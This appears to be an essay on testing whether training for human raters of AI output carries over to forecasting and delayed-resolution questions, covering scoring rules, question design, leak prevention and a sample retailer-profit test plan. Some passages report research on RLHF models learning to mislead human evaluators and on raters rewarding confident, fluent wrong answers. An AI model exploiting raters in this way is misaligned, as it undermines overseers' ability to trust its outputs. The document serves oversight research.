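# Testing Trained Raters on Questions Whose Answers Arrive Later

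## What the test measures and why it needs answers that arrive later

Raters are people who judge the quality or correctness of what an AI system produces. Their employers can train them on questions with an answer key, but much of what they later rate has none. To find out whether the training still helps in those cases, researchers can have raters judge AI answers to questions that nobody in the test can settle yet, such as forecasts or the results of unpublished experiments, and score the judgements when the answers arrive. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done exactly this with trained raters of AI output. Most of the evidence comes from related studies of forecasters, analysts, doctors, untrained members of the public, and AI models acting as judges.

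### What raters do, and how they learn to do it

Developers use human ratings to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. People evaluate a set of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate those evaluations, and the developers then adjust the original model to score higher with the reward model. If the raters tend to approve a certain kind of mistake, the reward model will probably learn to score it highly.

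People also use ratings to compare finished systems. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to read AI-written research reports, three at a time, and award them gold, silver and bronze medals. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. A more detailed version took about 90 minutes because the experts also flagged irrelevant passages and checked whether the cited sources supported five to eight central claims.

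Rater training is some mix of practice on items with known answers, feedback on mistakes, and instruction about common errors, and it is often brief. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), 26 medical students rated AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. A physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected misunderstandings of the scoring rules, but not honest differences of opinion. The raters in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) worked through a tutorial and then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. Dunn, in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, suggested a more demanding approach in which raters are trained or screened on particularly hard cases with known answers before they see any real ones.

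All of this requires someone who knows the answer, or at least has a trusted opinion about it. A rater could learn to judge the practice material well and still prefer a confident, fluent, wrong answer when nobody can check it. Published findings give plenty of reason to expect this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that people rate assertive responses as more factual than they are and prefer responses that agree with them, and that automatic graders built to imitate human judgement favour longer responses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

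Such weaknesses may matter more once a model is trained on the ratings, since training then rewards whatever gets past the raters. Wen and colleagues reported that after RLHF with a general-purpose reward model, people checking the model's answers about long stories erred 48.2% of the time, up from 40.8%, although the model had barely become more accurate. That result is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, showed that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When the researchers fixed this and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They did not rerun the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

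### Three kinds of question

Finance is a convenient running example because it has firm rules, regular announcements and many arguments that are never settled. In each case below, an AI system has answered a question, and the rater must say how likely that answer is to be correct.

An answer-key question is one whose correct answer the test-maker already has. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. One concerns a business that leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to find the expense that belongs in the 2023 accounts. Under the simplified treatment for low-value assets, the business spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875.

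A delayed-resolution question has an answer that nobody involved in the test can know at the time of judging but that will become known later. For example, a question might ask whether a listed retailer's operating profit rose in the quarter that ended last month, when the retailer will not publish its accounts for another five weeks. This question has a sealed answer, because the figure is already fixed. A question about next year's profit would have an open outcome, because events have yet to decide it.

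A never-resolving question is one that nobody expects ever to have an authoritative answer. An example is whether the same retailer would be worth more today if it had bought its shops ten years ago instead of leasing them. An AI system can write a persuasive answer and a rater can grade it, but there will never be accounts showing what would have happened if the retailer had bought the shops.

Questions of this last kind are common in work that people would like to hand to AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about an AI system that nobody can safely test in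 the situations that matter. They argue that when people approve an answer to such a task, their approval does not indicate that the answer is correct.

### How judges do without the answer

The cleanest measurements of how a missing answer affects a judge come from AI judges. Krumdick and colleagues had human experts mark 1,200 AI responses as right or wrong, then asked language models to pick the correct response from pairs containing one of each. They measured agreement with the experts by kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had itself answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. Giving it an expert's reference answer raised the 0.30 to 0.83. The questions GPT-4o got wrong were presumably harder in every way, but the size of this increase suggests that the missing answer caused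 most of the drop in agreement. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference lowered agreement on those questions to 0.16. Newer models can answer many more questions themselves, so the problem affects fewer questions, but it has not obviously gone away.

People are also poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed members of the public AI answers, with the model's explanations, to trivia and to multiple-choice questions from fields that most of them did not know. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants assigned the higher probability to the right one only about 59 or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no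 better at telling right from wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the AI answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The participants were untrained, the models were older, and participants were told not to look anything up for the trivia, so trained raters with a search engine might do a good deal better.

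The search engine may help raters less than hoped. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that participants grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They also reanalyzed data from an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people conversing with a model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people simply answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rater who does this can score well on a test with an answer key, but the strategy is useless on questions where the rater knows nothing.

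### Why a held-out answer key is not enough

A simple way to test training is to hold some keyed questions back from the practice set and see how the raters do on them. This is easy and gives a result the same day, and anyone training raters should probably do it. But it has several weaknesses as evidence about questions without a key.

Raters may find or remember the answer. The rule on leased telephones is in accounting textbooks, and a rater who has read it is recalling the answer, however good or bad the AI's argument is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists judges who already know the answer as a source of contamination, which researchers try to control by first asking judges the question directly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI forecasters: a model may seem to predict well because it saw the same examples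 in training. Human raters have this problem too if they consult a chatbot that has seen the benchmark. A rater who has the answer is doing a different and much easier job, as GPT-4o's jump from 0.30 to 0.83 illustrates.

A test-maker who knows which responses are wrong can also unintentionally give the answers away through the selection of responses or questions. Krumdick and colleagues built every pair from one right and one wrong response. They note that this does not reflect how judges work in practice and that large differences in quality could make the choice fairly easy. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to spread the models' confidence evenly, which left the models right on between 50 and 63% of them. A rater who practises on sets like these could learn that roughly half the answers are wrong, or that wrong answers tend to be clumsier, and these patterns may not hold elsewhere.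 With a delayed question, the test-maker does not know the answer and so cannot leak it, though a careless choice of questions can still make one outcome more likely.

A test with an answer key tends to leave out questions without clear answers, so it samples the part of the job that is easiest to check. Krumdick and colleagues asked for questions with unambiguous answers, spent about an hour on each, and still discarded the 14% of responses on which their annotators reached no clear verdict. They also inspected 40 reference answers from an existing benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned. Dunn had trouble finding questions hard enough that credible sources get them wrong but clear-cut enough to have an objective answer. Ordinary rating work is less clear-cut. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking factual claims in news answers reached an agreement of only 0.39, on a scale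 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed 55% of the time on which of two reports was better, or 83% if a tie against a preference counts as half an agreement.

Delayed questions only partly fix this. They too need a clear resolution, and the retailer's profit is an exact number once the accounts are out. But they do reproduce the rater's position at the moment of judging, with an AI's argument to weigh and no answer to compare it with.

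### From the practice set to questions that never resolve

The reasoning behind the test runs as follows.

1. Train one group of raters on answer-key questions, and leave a comparable group untrained.
2. Show both groups AI answers to delayed questions. Each rater states a probability that each answer is correct, and the researchers lock these judgements before anyone can know.
3. Score both groups when the answers arrive. If the trained group does better by more than luck would explain, the training has transferred, meaning that it has caused improvement on questions unlike those used in training.
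4. Infer that the training also helps on never-resolving questions. This is an assumption, and the scores cannot establish it.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same gap in the training of AI systems. Developers can train a system on tasks that are easier to supervise than the ones they care about, but they must then predict how the training will generalise, because they cannot directly evaluate performance on the target tasks. A delayed test narrows the gap because it lets one argue from questions that nobody could check at the time, rather than from questions that somebody could, to questions that nobody will ever check. The remaining gap may not be small, and a later section argues that it isn't.

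A disappointing result would be ambiguous as well. Judging an argument about next quarter's profit takes some skill at forecasting, which the training may not have taught. AI models, at least, can reason well about science without forecasting well, according to the title of *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). Trained raters might do badly on forecasts even if they had become better judges of reasoning, which is one argument for including sealed answers.

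### Three ways to measure a judgement

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the AI's answer proves right and 0 if it proves wrong, and a lower score is better. If a rater gives 90% to two AI answers about company profits and only the first proves right, the first rating scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% to everything. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) scored AI forecasters on 1,499 questions that resolved several months later, and the three models it reports scored between 0.134 and 0.179.

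Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. If a rater gives each of twenty answers an 80% chance of being right and sixteen prove right, the rater is well calibrated at that level. If only eleven (55%) prove right, the rater is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to answers that prove right than to answers that prove wrong. Suppose a rater gave 90% and 60% to two answers that proved right, and 70% and 40% to two that proved wrong. The right answer has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 60% against 70%), so discrimination is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Statisticians call this number the area under the curve, or AUC.

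It helps to separate calibration from the ability to tell good answers from bad, because training can improve the Brier score without improving that ability. Suppose an AI system is right 60% of the time. An untrained rater who trusts it and gives every answer a 90% chance of being right will have an average Brier score of 0.33. A trained rater who has learned only that the system is often wrong, and gives every answer a 60% chance, will average a better score of 0.24 and be perfectly calibrated. Yet this rater is no better at telling good answers from bad, and the improvement depends on knowing how often the system is right, which nobody knows for questions that never resolve.

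## Choosing and preparing the questions

Questions that nobody can answer yet are easy to find, but it is harder to find ones whose answers will arrive on time and on which good judges of arguments would do better than poor judges.

The test-maker has to ask questions whose answers aren't known yet and wait for the answers. Asking about the recent past and stopping raters from looking up the answers would be quicker, but less reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method works badly for AI forecasters, and some of its reasons apply to people too. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but the filter is unreliable. The committee announced in October 2024 that Nihon Hidankyo had won the Nobel Peace Prize. A search for the group restricted to January to September of that year still returned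 a page, dated 14 January, that mentioned the prize. Even without searching, people can remember answers from the news.

### Where delayed questions come from

Test-makers can ask about public events, pending experiments or unreleased data. The table compares them.

| | Public events | Pending experiments | Unreleased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Days to months, as the test-maker chooses | Weeks if the study is finished, years for some drug trials | Days to weeks, often on a known timetable |
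| Cost | Low | High if the test-maker runs the experiment, low if someone else does | Low |
| Subject range | Wide, but tilted towards politics and economics | Technical, and limited by who will share results | Whatever companies and statistical offices count |
| Settling the answer | Easy for famous events, hard for obscure ones that may not have happened | Easy if the researchers fixed the measure of success beforehand, but some results never appear | Usually one number in one place, though publishers may revise it |
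| Open or sealed | Open | Open until the data are in, then sealed | Sealed once the period has ended |

Questions about public events are the easiest to find in bulk. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch produced their 1,499 questions in six days, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. The subjects included drug approvals, court cases, hurricanes and whether Coco Gauff would be the women's tennis player of the year. Most of the questions came from news stories, so they covered current affairs more than science. Ready-made collections can be much more heavily weighted toward one subject. Of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts, according to a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. Users of the prediction market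 Manifold also ask about their own daily lives, such as whether they will go to the gym that day.

Pending experiments are probably closest to the technical work that people would most like raters to judge well, but they are expensive to run. A test-maker can avoid that expense by using results from researchers who have finished a study but not published it, provided they are willing to share the results and keep them confidential.

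Questions about unreleased data are easy to write and have clear answers. For example, one of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether battery-electric cars would make up at least 6.5% of new registrations in Italy in November 2025. But only a few kinds of argument apply to such a number, so good results might be weak evidence about other subjects.

### Open outcomes and sealed answers

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) distinguish uncertainty due to intrinsic randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A table-tennis fan predicting the next set faces both, because the fan may not know the players well and a breeze may move the ball. With a sealed answer, only the lack of knowledge remains. A perfect judge with enough evidence could be certain whether the retailer's profit rose last quarter,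 but not whether it will rise next year.

This affects how to read a score. Suppose an AI's answer has a true chance q of proving right and a rater gives it probability p. The rater's expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the rater's error, and the second measures chance in the outcome, which no skill can remove. If q is 70%, a perfect judge says 70% and still has an expected score of 0.21. For a sealed answer, q is either 0 or 1, so the second term is 0 and a perfect judge scores 0.

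When trained and untrained raters judge the same items, the second term is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison, at least on average. But open outcomes add noise, and they can leave little room for skill to improve the score. If every answer has a true chance of either 40% or 60%, a perfect judge has an expected score of 0.24, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Hardly any test could detect an improvement within that 0.01 gap.

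Many real questions are partly settled and partly open when forecasters answer them. Bosse and colleagues asked whether coal would supply at least 16% of American electricity in October 2025, and their AI forecasters researched the question in the last third of that month, when most of the electricity had already been generated. An experiment's result can also be nearly settled before anyone runs it, as when two AI methods would rank the same way every time someone tested them. Chance plays a larger part in a drug trial, where it affects which patients recover.

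Sealed answers seem the better default for a test of rater training, because the scores depend more on how well raters judge the argument and less on luck. However, somebody already knows the answers and might leak them. Some open outcomes are worth including if the raters will judge forecasts in their real work, but the researchers should report the two scores separately.

### How hard the questions should be

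If nobody can do better than chance on the questions, trained raters will score about the same as untrained ones, and the test will show no transfer however good the training was. Studies of experts suggest this could easily happen.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (a separate study from the one on RLHF), Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers pairs of ideas from their own field, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts, five for each of five topics, spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote of the five was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search got 64.4%.

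With only 45 pairs, the experts' figure could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction, so they may have had some skill. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the figure. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, not much more than the roughly 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

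On the full set of 1,585 pairs, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 52% to 77% after tuning, so the descriptions must have contained something that predicted the results. People might be able to learn it too. But a course on spotting weak arguments probably wouldn't teach it, so a test made of such pairs could well make the course look like a failure.

Doctors have done no better with drug trials. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists for the probability that each of five ongoing trials in their subspecialty would succeed. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%, and an algorithm trained on past success rates scored 0.19. The oncologists knew roughly how often trials succeed (they expected 34%, and 40% did) but could barely tell which ones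 would, with a discrimination of 0.52. The sample of trials was small, and these oncologists had no training in forecasting, unlike those in a trial described later.

Neuroscience looks more promising. Luo and colleagues showed 171 experts two versions of a recent paper's abstract, one with the results altered, and asked which was genuine. The experts were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% on the fifth of answers where they rated their own expertise highest. Language models averaged 81.4%. Questions like these leave room to detect an improvement, because experts do better than chance but worse than the models. However, the papers had already been published, so a test with delayed answers would need abstracts obtained before publication.

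Questions can also be too easy to get right without judging arguments. Of Bosse and colleagues' questions, 70.6% resolved "no". Someone who gave every question a 29% chance of "yes" would have had a Brier score of about 0.21, not much worse than the 0.179 of the weakest AI model they report. Questions about whether a large institution would follow through on an announcement within three months almost always resolved "no". Metaculus, a platform where people forecast public events, instructs its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo. This is sensible advice, but a rater who learned it in training could do well by marking down every AI answer that predicted a change, without reading the argument.

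A simple rule can beat sophisticated forecasters. Wu, Lu and colleagues, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six AI models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. None was right more than 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. A later section describes a similar result from a tournament on existential risks. The researchers should therefore choose a few simple rules in advance and score them alongside the raters. If the trained group cannot beat the best rule, its advantage over the untrained group may come only from having learned that rule.

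The test-maker can also prevent much of the problem when writing the questions. Bosse and colleagues told their system to aim for questions to which a reasonable forecaster would assign a probability between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. They also wanted questions on which two good forecasters could differ by at least 20 percentage points and more research would lead to a better answer. If a question has a numerical threshold, changing the threshold often fixes the problem. For example, if a retailer's profit nearly always rises by about 4% a year, the test-maker can ask whether it will rise by more than 4%.

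Keeping the questions similar in difficulty also makes the average score easier to interpret. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with an even chance and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-chance questions averages 0.125. Another forecaster knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance questions. This forecaster averages about 0.10 and looks better, since lower scores are better.

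### Writing an item

Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the 2050 edition of a named report on political freedom. Bosse and colleagues give similar advice. A question about war between China and Taiwan could ask whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Missile fire is easier to define than war, but a rater could be right about whether war breaks out and still get the missile question wrong.

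Even questions about company accounts need careful wording. "Did the retailer's profit rise?" doesn't specify whether profit is measured before or after tax, or whether the comparison is with the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier. The choice of comparison can change the answer for a shop that makes most of its money at Christmas.

The question should name a source that will certainly exist by the closing date. Bosse and colleagues warn against relying on a report that some consultancy might publish, though a regular publication is fine. The question should also specify which version of the figure counts, and the wording "as first published" avoids most arguments about this. In 2002 Enron drastically changed its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer hold the original numbers.

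Each question needs an opening date, a closing date and a time zone, and every possible answer must be checkable by the closing date. Suppose a study that ends in 2027 includes a question about whether a company will go bankrupt before 2036. By 2027 the question can only have resolved "yes", so if the researchers score only the questions that have resolved by then, a rater who notices this can infer the answer. Paleka and colleagues found similar flaws in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

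Sometimes the answer never comes, and the test-maker has to annul the question so that it counts for nobody. Bosse and colleagues describe three such cases. In one, a US government shutdown stopped the data collection, and in the other two the named source didn't publish the necessary figure. Metaculus asks question writers to consider how their rules would work if something unexpected happened, which for a retailer might be a merger or a change of accounting year. Its own staff decide whether to annul a question. In a test of raters, whoever decides should not be able to see the ratings, since annulling a few awkward questions could create or remove a difference between the groups. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so it makes sense to write some spares.

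Yes-or-no questions are simple to score, but bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Suppose an AI's argument is worthless, and one rater sees this while another is persuaded and gives the answer an 80% chance. On a yes-or-no question with even odds, the perceptive rater can do no better than say 50%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the persuaded rater's expected score is 0.34. With ten equally likely answers, the perceptive rater says 10% and has an expected score of 0.09, while the persuaded rater's is 0.58, so the gap between them grows from 0.09 to 0.49.

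Chandak and colleagues give a sample question about who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The answer must be a full name, and the source is the parliament's official announcement. Someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers match, but Chandak and colleagues used language models for this and found them accurate at least 95% of the time. Multiple-choice questions avoid the matching and keep much of the benefit.

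Changing a question's format can also change which skill it tests. In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen, but 79.2% of the time when picking which of four techniques would make it happen. Training raters might improve one of these skills without improving the other.

### Letting AI write and settle the questions

AI can now do much of this work, as Bosse and colleagues' system shows. They gave it 2,500 pieces of text, 2,000 of them news articles and the rest discussions of large American companies' future revenue. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 draft questions, each with precise rules for settling it. Other agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to settle automatically. Only about one in nine remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

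Several months later, three AI agents researched each answer, and a fourth from another company stepped in on the 131 questions where they disagreed. To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 questions by hand, annulled three of them, and found that the system had made four mistakes. Two were a "yes" that should have been a "no" or the reverse, and the other two were questions that the system should have annulled. From this check, the researchers estimate that about 4% of all the questions needed annulment (plausible range 1 to 8%) and that the system resolved about 5% wrongly (2 to 10%).

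These figures are good, but a separate group of expert forecasters was more critical, rejecting 8% of a sample of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and about 17% more as trivial or uninteresting. Metaculus (2026) also runs a fully automated series, with about 60 questions every two weeks, and expects it to be slightly noisier than its main tournament.

The damage from wrong resolutions is easy to calculate when each rater simply marks an AI answer as right or wrong. Let a be the share of judgements that are truly correct, and let e be the share of questions that the resolver gets the wrong way round, independently of what the raters think. A rater gets credit for being right when the resolver is also right, or for being wrong when the resolver is also wrong. So

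measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

Subtracting the untrained group's measured accuracy from the trained group's cancels the lone e and leaves the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. An error rate of 5% would make true accuracies of 70% and 60% appear as 68% and 59%, shrinking the difference from ten points to nine. An error rate of 2% would shrink it to 9.6 points.

That is a small loss, but errors may be related to the raters' views. AI resolvers had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with obscure events that may not have happened. In one case, they wrongly inferred from a lack of search results that the US Treasury had not added certain names to its sanctions list. If a resolver tends to resolve questions as "no" when it finds nothing, raters who lean towards "no" get undeserved credit, which could create a false difference between the groups.

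The simplest precaution for a test of raters is to have people settle the questions. The expert averaged 13 minutes per question, so 200 questions would take about 43 hours. AI could still do most of the drafting.

### Leaks and the lock time

A rater who can look up a good forecast doesn't need to judge the AI's argument. The most obvious source is a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works roughly as a probability. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for some of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, found that 442 of 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given and none had reliably beaten it, though some had too few resolved questions to test. A rater who copied the price would therefore look like an excellent judge.

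AI forecasters have become another good source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. The comparison involves some extrapolation, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. A newer comparison, in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), avoids this problem because ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems worked on the same live questions. The professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

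Good AI forecasts are also cheap. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.40 a question for the most successful systems in an autumn 2025 tournament. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets anyone search the predictions and reasoning of three AI forecasting companies for free, next to the predictions of experts and the public. An ordinary chatbot would presumably do worse than these systems, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* also cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate.

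If everyone copies, the two groups will look alike and the test will not detect any real transfer. If the training makes people search more diligently, the trained raters will look better, but that diligence may not help on questions with nothing to look up.

Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd, which allows everybody to see the crowd's forecast. This is fair, but Dominus' figures suggest that very few raters would have an edge to measure. To prevent copying, it seems more practical to choose questions that no market covers and have raters work in supervised sessions with a fixed set of documents and no outside search or chatbot. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems competing against them for the same reason. For questions about company accounts, raters could copy stock analysts' published forecasts much as they could copy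 a market price, so small retailers that few analysts follow are better than famous ones.

Sealed answers can leak through a preprint, a conference talk or an early trading statement. Someone other than the raters should search for each answer just before the judgements are due and remove any item whose result is already public. It also helps to ask the raters what they already know about each item. Wen and colleagues discarded three judgements because the experts had already read about both ideas.

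The wording of a question can also give away the answer. More than 40% of the questions selected by Chandak and colleagues' system initially contained the answer, because a language model had written them from news reports of what happened. Delayed questions avoid this mistake, but a one-sided background summary can still steer raters.

Finally, people who judge later know more. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with the Manifold market, whose final price reflects everything traders learned before the question resolved. For a fair comparison, the paper also uses the last price before each model's training data ended, where one was available. Even a short delay may matter. Bosse and colleagues found that breaking a question into smaller ones improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, but they researched the smaller questions two days after the main ones, so fresher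 news may account for a little of the gain. Trained raters could get the same advantage if their course meant they started rating a week after the untrained group.

The remedy is a common lock time, after which no one in either group can change a judgement. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a similar "spot" score, which counts only the prediction that stands at a specified time. Even with a lock time, a rater who finishes on the last day has seen more news than one who finishes on the first, so both groups should either work on the same day or spread their work evenly over the same days. The AI answers need a cut-off date too. When Bosse and colleagues tested a model released after their October research, they gave it the material they had already collected so that it would not benefit from later news.

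### A specification for the retailer questions

In a set of questions about retailers, many answers can also depend on the same event. If shoppers spend less everywhere, many profits will fall together, and whichever group of raters happened to be more pessimistic will look more accurate. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with political questions that all depend on who wins one election. Using several countries and types of shop helps, and so does repeating the test in another quarter.

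The specification below is for a test in February 2027. A question about an imaginary furniture chain might read: "Will Oakline's operating profit for 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, as first published, be more than 4% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier?" Each rater sees the AI's answer and argument and gives the probability that the answer is correct.

| Part of the test | Rule |
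|---|---|
| Companies | Listed retailers in at least four countries, selling different kinds of goods, with quarterly accounts and few published analyst forecasts. Each made an operating profit in the comparison quarter, so that percentage changes make sense. |
| Sealed items | Operating profit for 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, for companies due to report between 8 March and 16 April 2027. |
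| Open items | The same question for 1 May to 31 July 2027, for companies due to report by 30 September 2027. Scored separately. |
| Format | Half ask whether profit will rise by more than the company's median annual change over the past 12 quarters. Half ask which of five ranges the change will fall in, each covering about a fifth of past changes. |
| AI answers | One answer with its argument per item, from one named model, using only documents public by 19 February 2027. The test-makers do not edit the answers or choose among them. |
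| Rating session | Monday 22 February 2027, for both groups, under supervision. Everyone has the same documents and no outside search or chatbot. |
| Lock time | 17:00 UTC that day. |
| Leak check | Just before the session, someone who is not a rater searches for early results and removes any item with a public answer. Raters skip companies they have worked for or hold shares in. |
| Source | The company's first published accounts for the quarter. Later corrections do not count. |
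| Annulment | No accounts by the closing date, a merger that prevents comparison, or a changed accounting period or definition of operating profit. An annulled item counts for nobody. |
| Resolution | Two people who cannot see the ratings read the figure separately. A third settles disagreements. |
| Simple rules to beat | Give every answer 50% on the yes-or-no items and 20% on the others. Separately, give 80% to any answer that predicts a repeat of the previous quarter's result and 20% to any other. |

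## Setting up the comparison between trained and untrained raters

Once the questions are ready, the researchers randomly assign raters to a training course or to a control task of the same length, so that the two groups differ only in the training. Both groups then judge a mix of delayed-resolution and answer-key questions that did not appear in the course.

### Assigning raters and filling the control group's time

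People who choose training, or choose it early, may already be better judges. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) studied business students who played a training game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It compared those who had already played with those who hadn't yet. The students picked their own sessions, and those who trained first scored a little higher on a three-question test of reflective thinking (2.44 against 2.18). The game might have caused that difference, or more reflective students might have signed up earlier. The main result held after adjusting for the difference in scores, but assigning sessions by lottery would have made early sign-ups an unlikely explanation from the start.

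In a small study, random assignment can still put most of the experienced raters in one group. To prevent this, the researchers can sort raters by experience and randomly assign them to groups within each level. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a set of experiments on fact-checking with AI help, took a similar precaution by spreading people from an earlier experiment evenly across the new ones, and it let nobody take part in more than one condition. The course materials should stay private until the last session, because a control rater who has heard what the course taught is no longer untrained. The researchers can offer the control group the course afterwards.

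If the control group does nothing, the trained raters could do better simply because they have spent hours using the rating form and reading AI answers. It seems better to have the control group rate the same practice answers for the same number of hours, but without the answer key or any teaching. Any difference between the groups should then come from the feedback and instruction. Both groups should also hear how often the AI was right in the practice set. Otherwise the trained group might do better just from knowing that figure, like the rater described earlier who gave every answer a 60% chance.

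### Matching the questions

Matching questions for difficulty is hard when nobody knows the answers to half of them. The easiest way is to write both kinds from the same template. For each retailer in the February 2027 test, the delayed question is about operating profit in the quarter ending 31 January 2027. An answer-key question can be about the quarter ending 31 January 2026 and use only documents that were public by 19 February 2026. Each rater sees one question per retailer, chosen at random, because the documents for the later quarter would reveal the earlier result.

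An AI system might have memorized the earlier accounts during training, which would make its answers to the answer-key questions unusually good. Removing company names and years from the documents given to the AI and the raters would reduce this risk and make it harder for raters to tell which questions already have an answer. The two kinds of question should appear in random order, so that tiredness affects both equally.

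The match may still be poor. If shops had an unusual winter, the AI might be right about 70% of the earlier quarters and 50% of the later ones. Once the answers arrive, researchers can check the match using the control group's scores. If the control raters did about equally well on both kinds of question, the questions were probably about equally hard for people without the training.

### What each comparison rules out

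The invented Brier scores below (lower is better) show why the test needs both groups and both kinds of question.

| | Answer-key questions, before training | Answer-key questions, after training | Delayed questions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Trained group | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Trained group's advantage | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The trained group improved by 0.09. The control group improved by 0.03 without the course, perhaps through practice or because the later questions were easier. The course itself therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the trained group's improvement.

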